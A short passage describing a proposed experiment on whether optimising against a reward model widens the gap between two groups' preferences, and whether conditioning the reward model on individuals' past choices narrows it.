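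To measure amplification, the researcher would then use the reward model to select answers or train a model, and count how often each group gets A. If 60% of X and 45% of Y prefer A, but the gap in how often they get it is well above 15 points, optimisation would have widened the difference. Repeating the test with a reward model that is given people's past choices would show whether the gap shrinks towards 15 points as the model gets more information about individuals.
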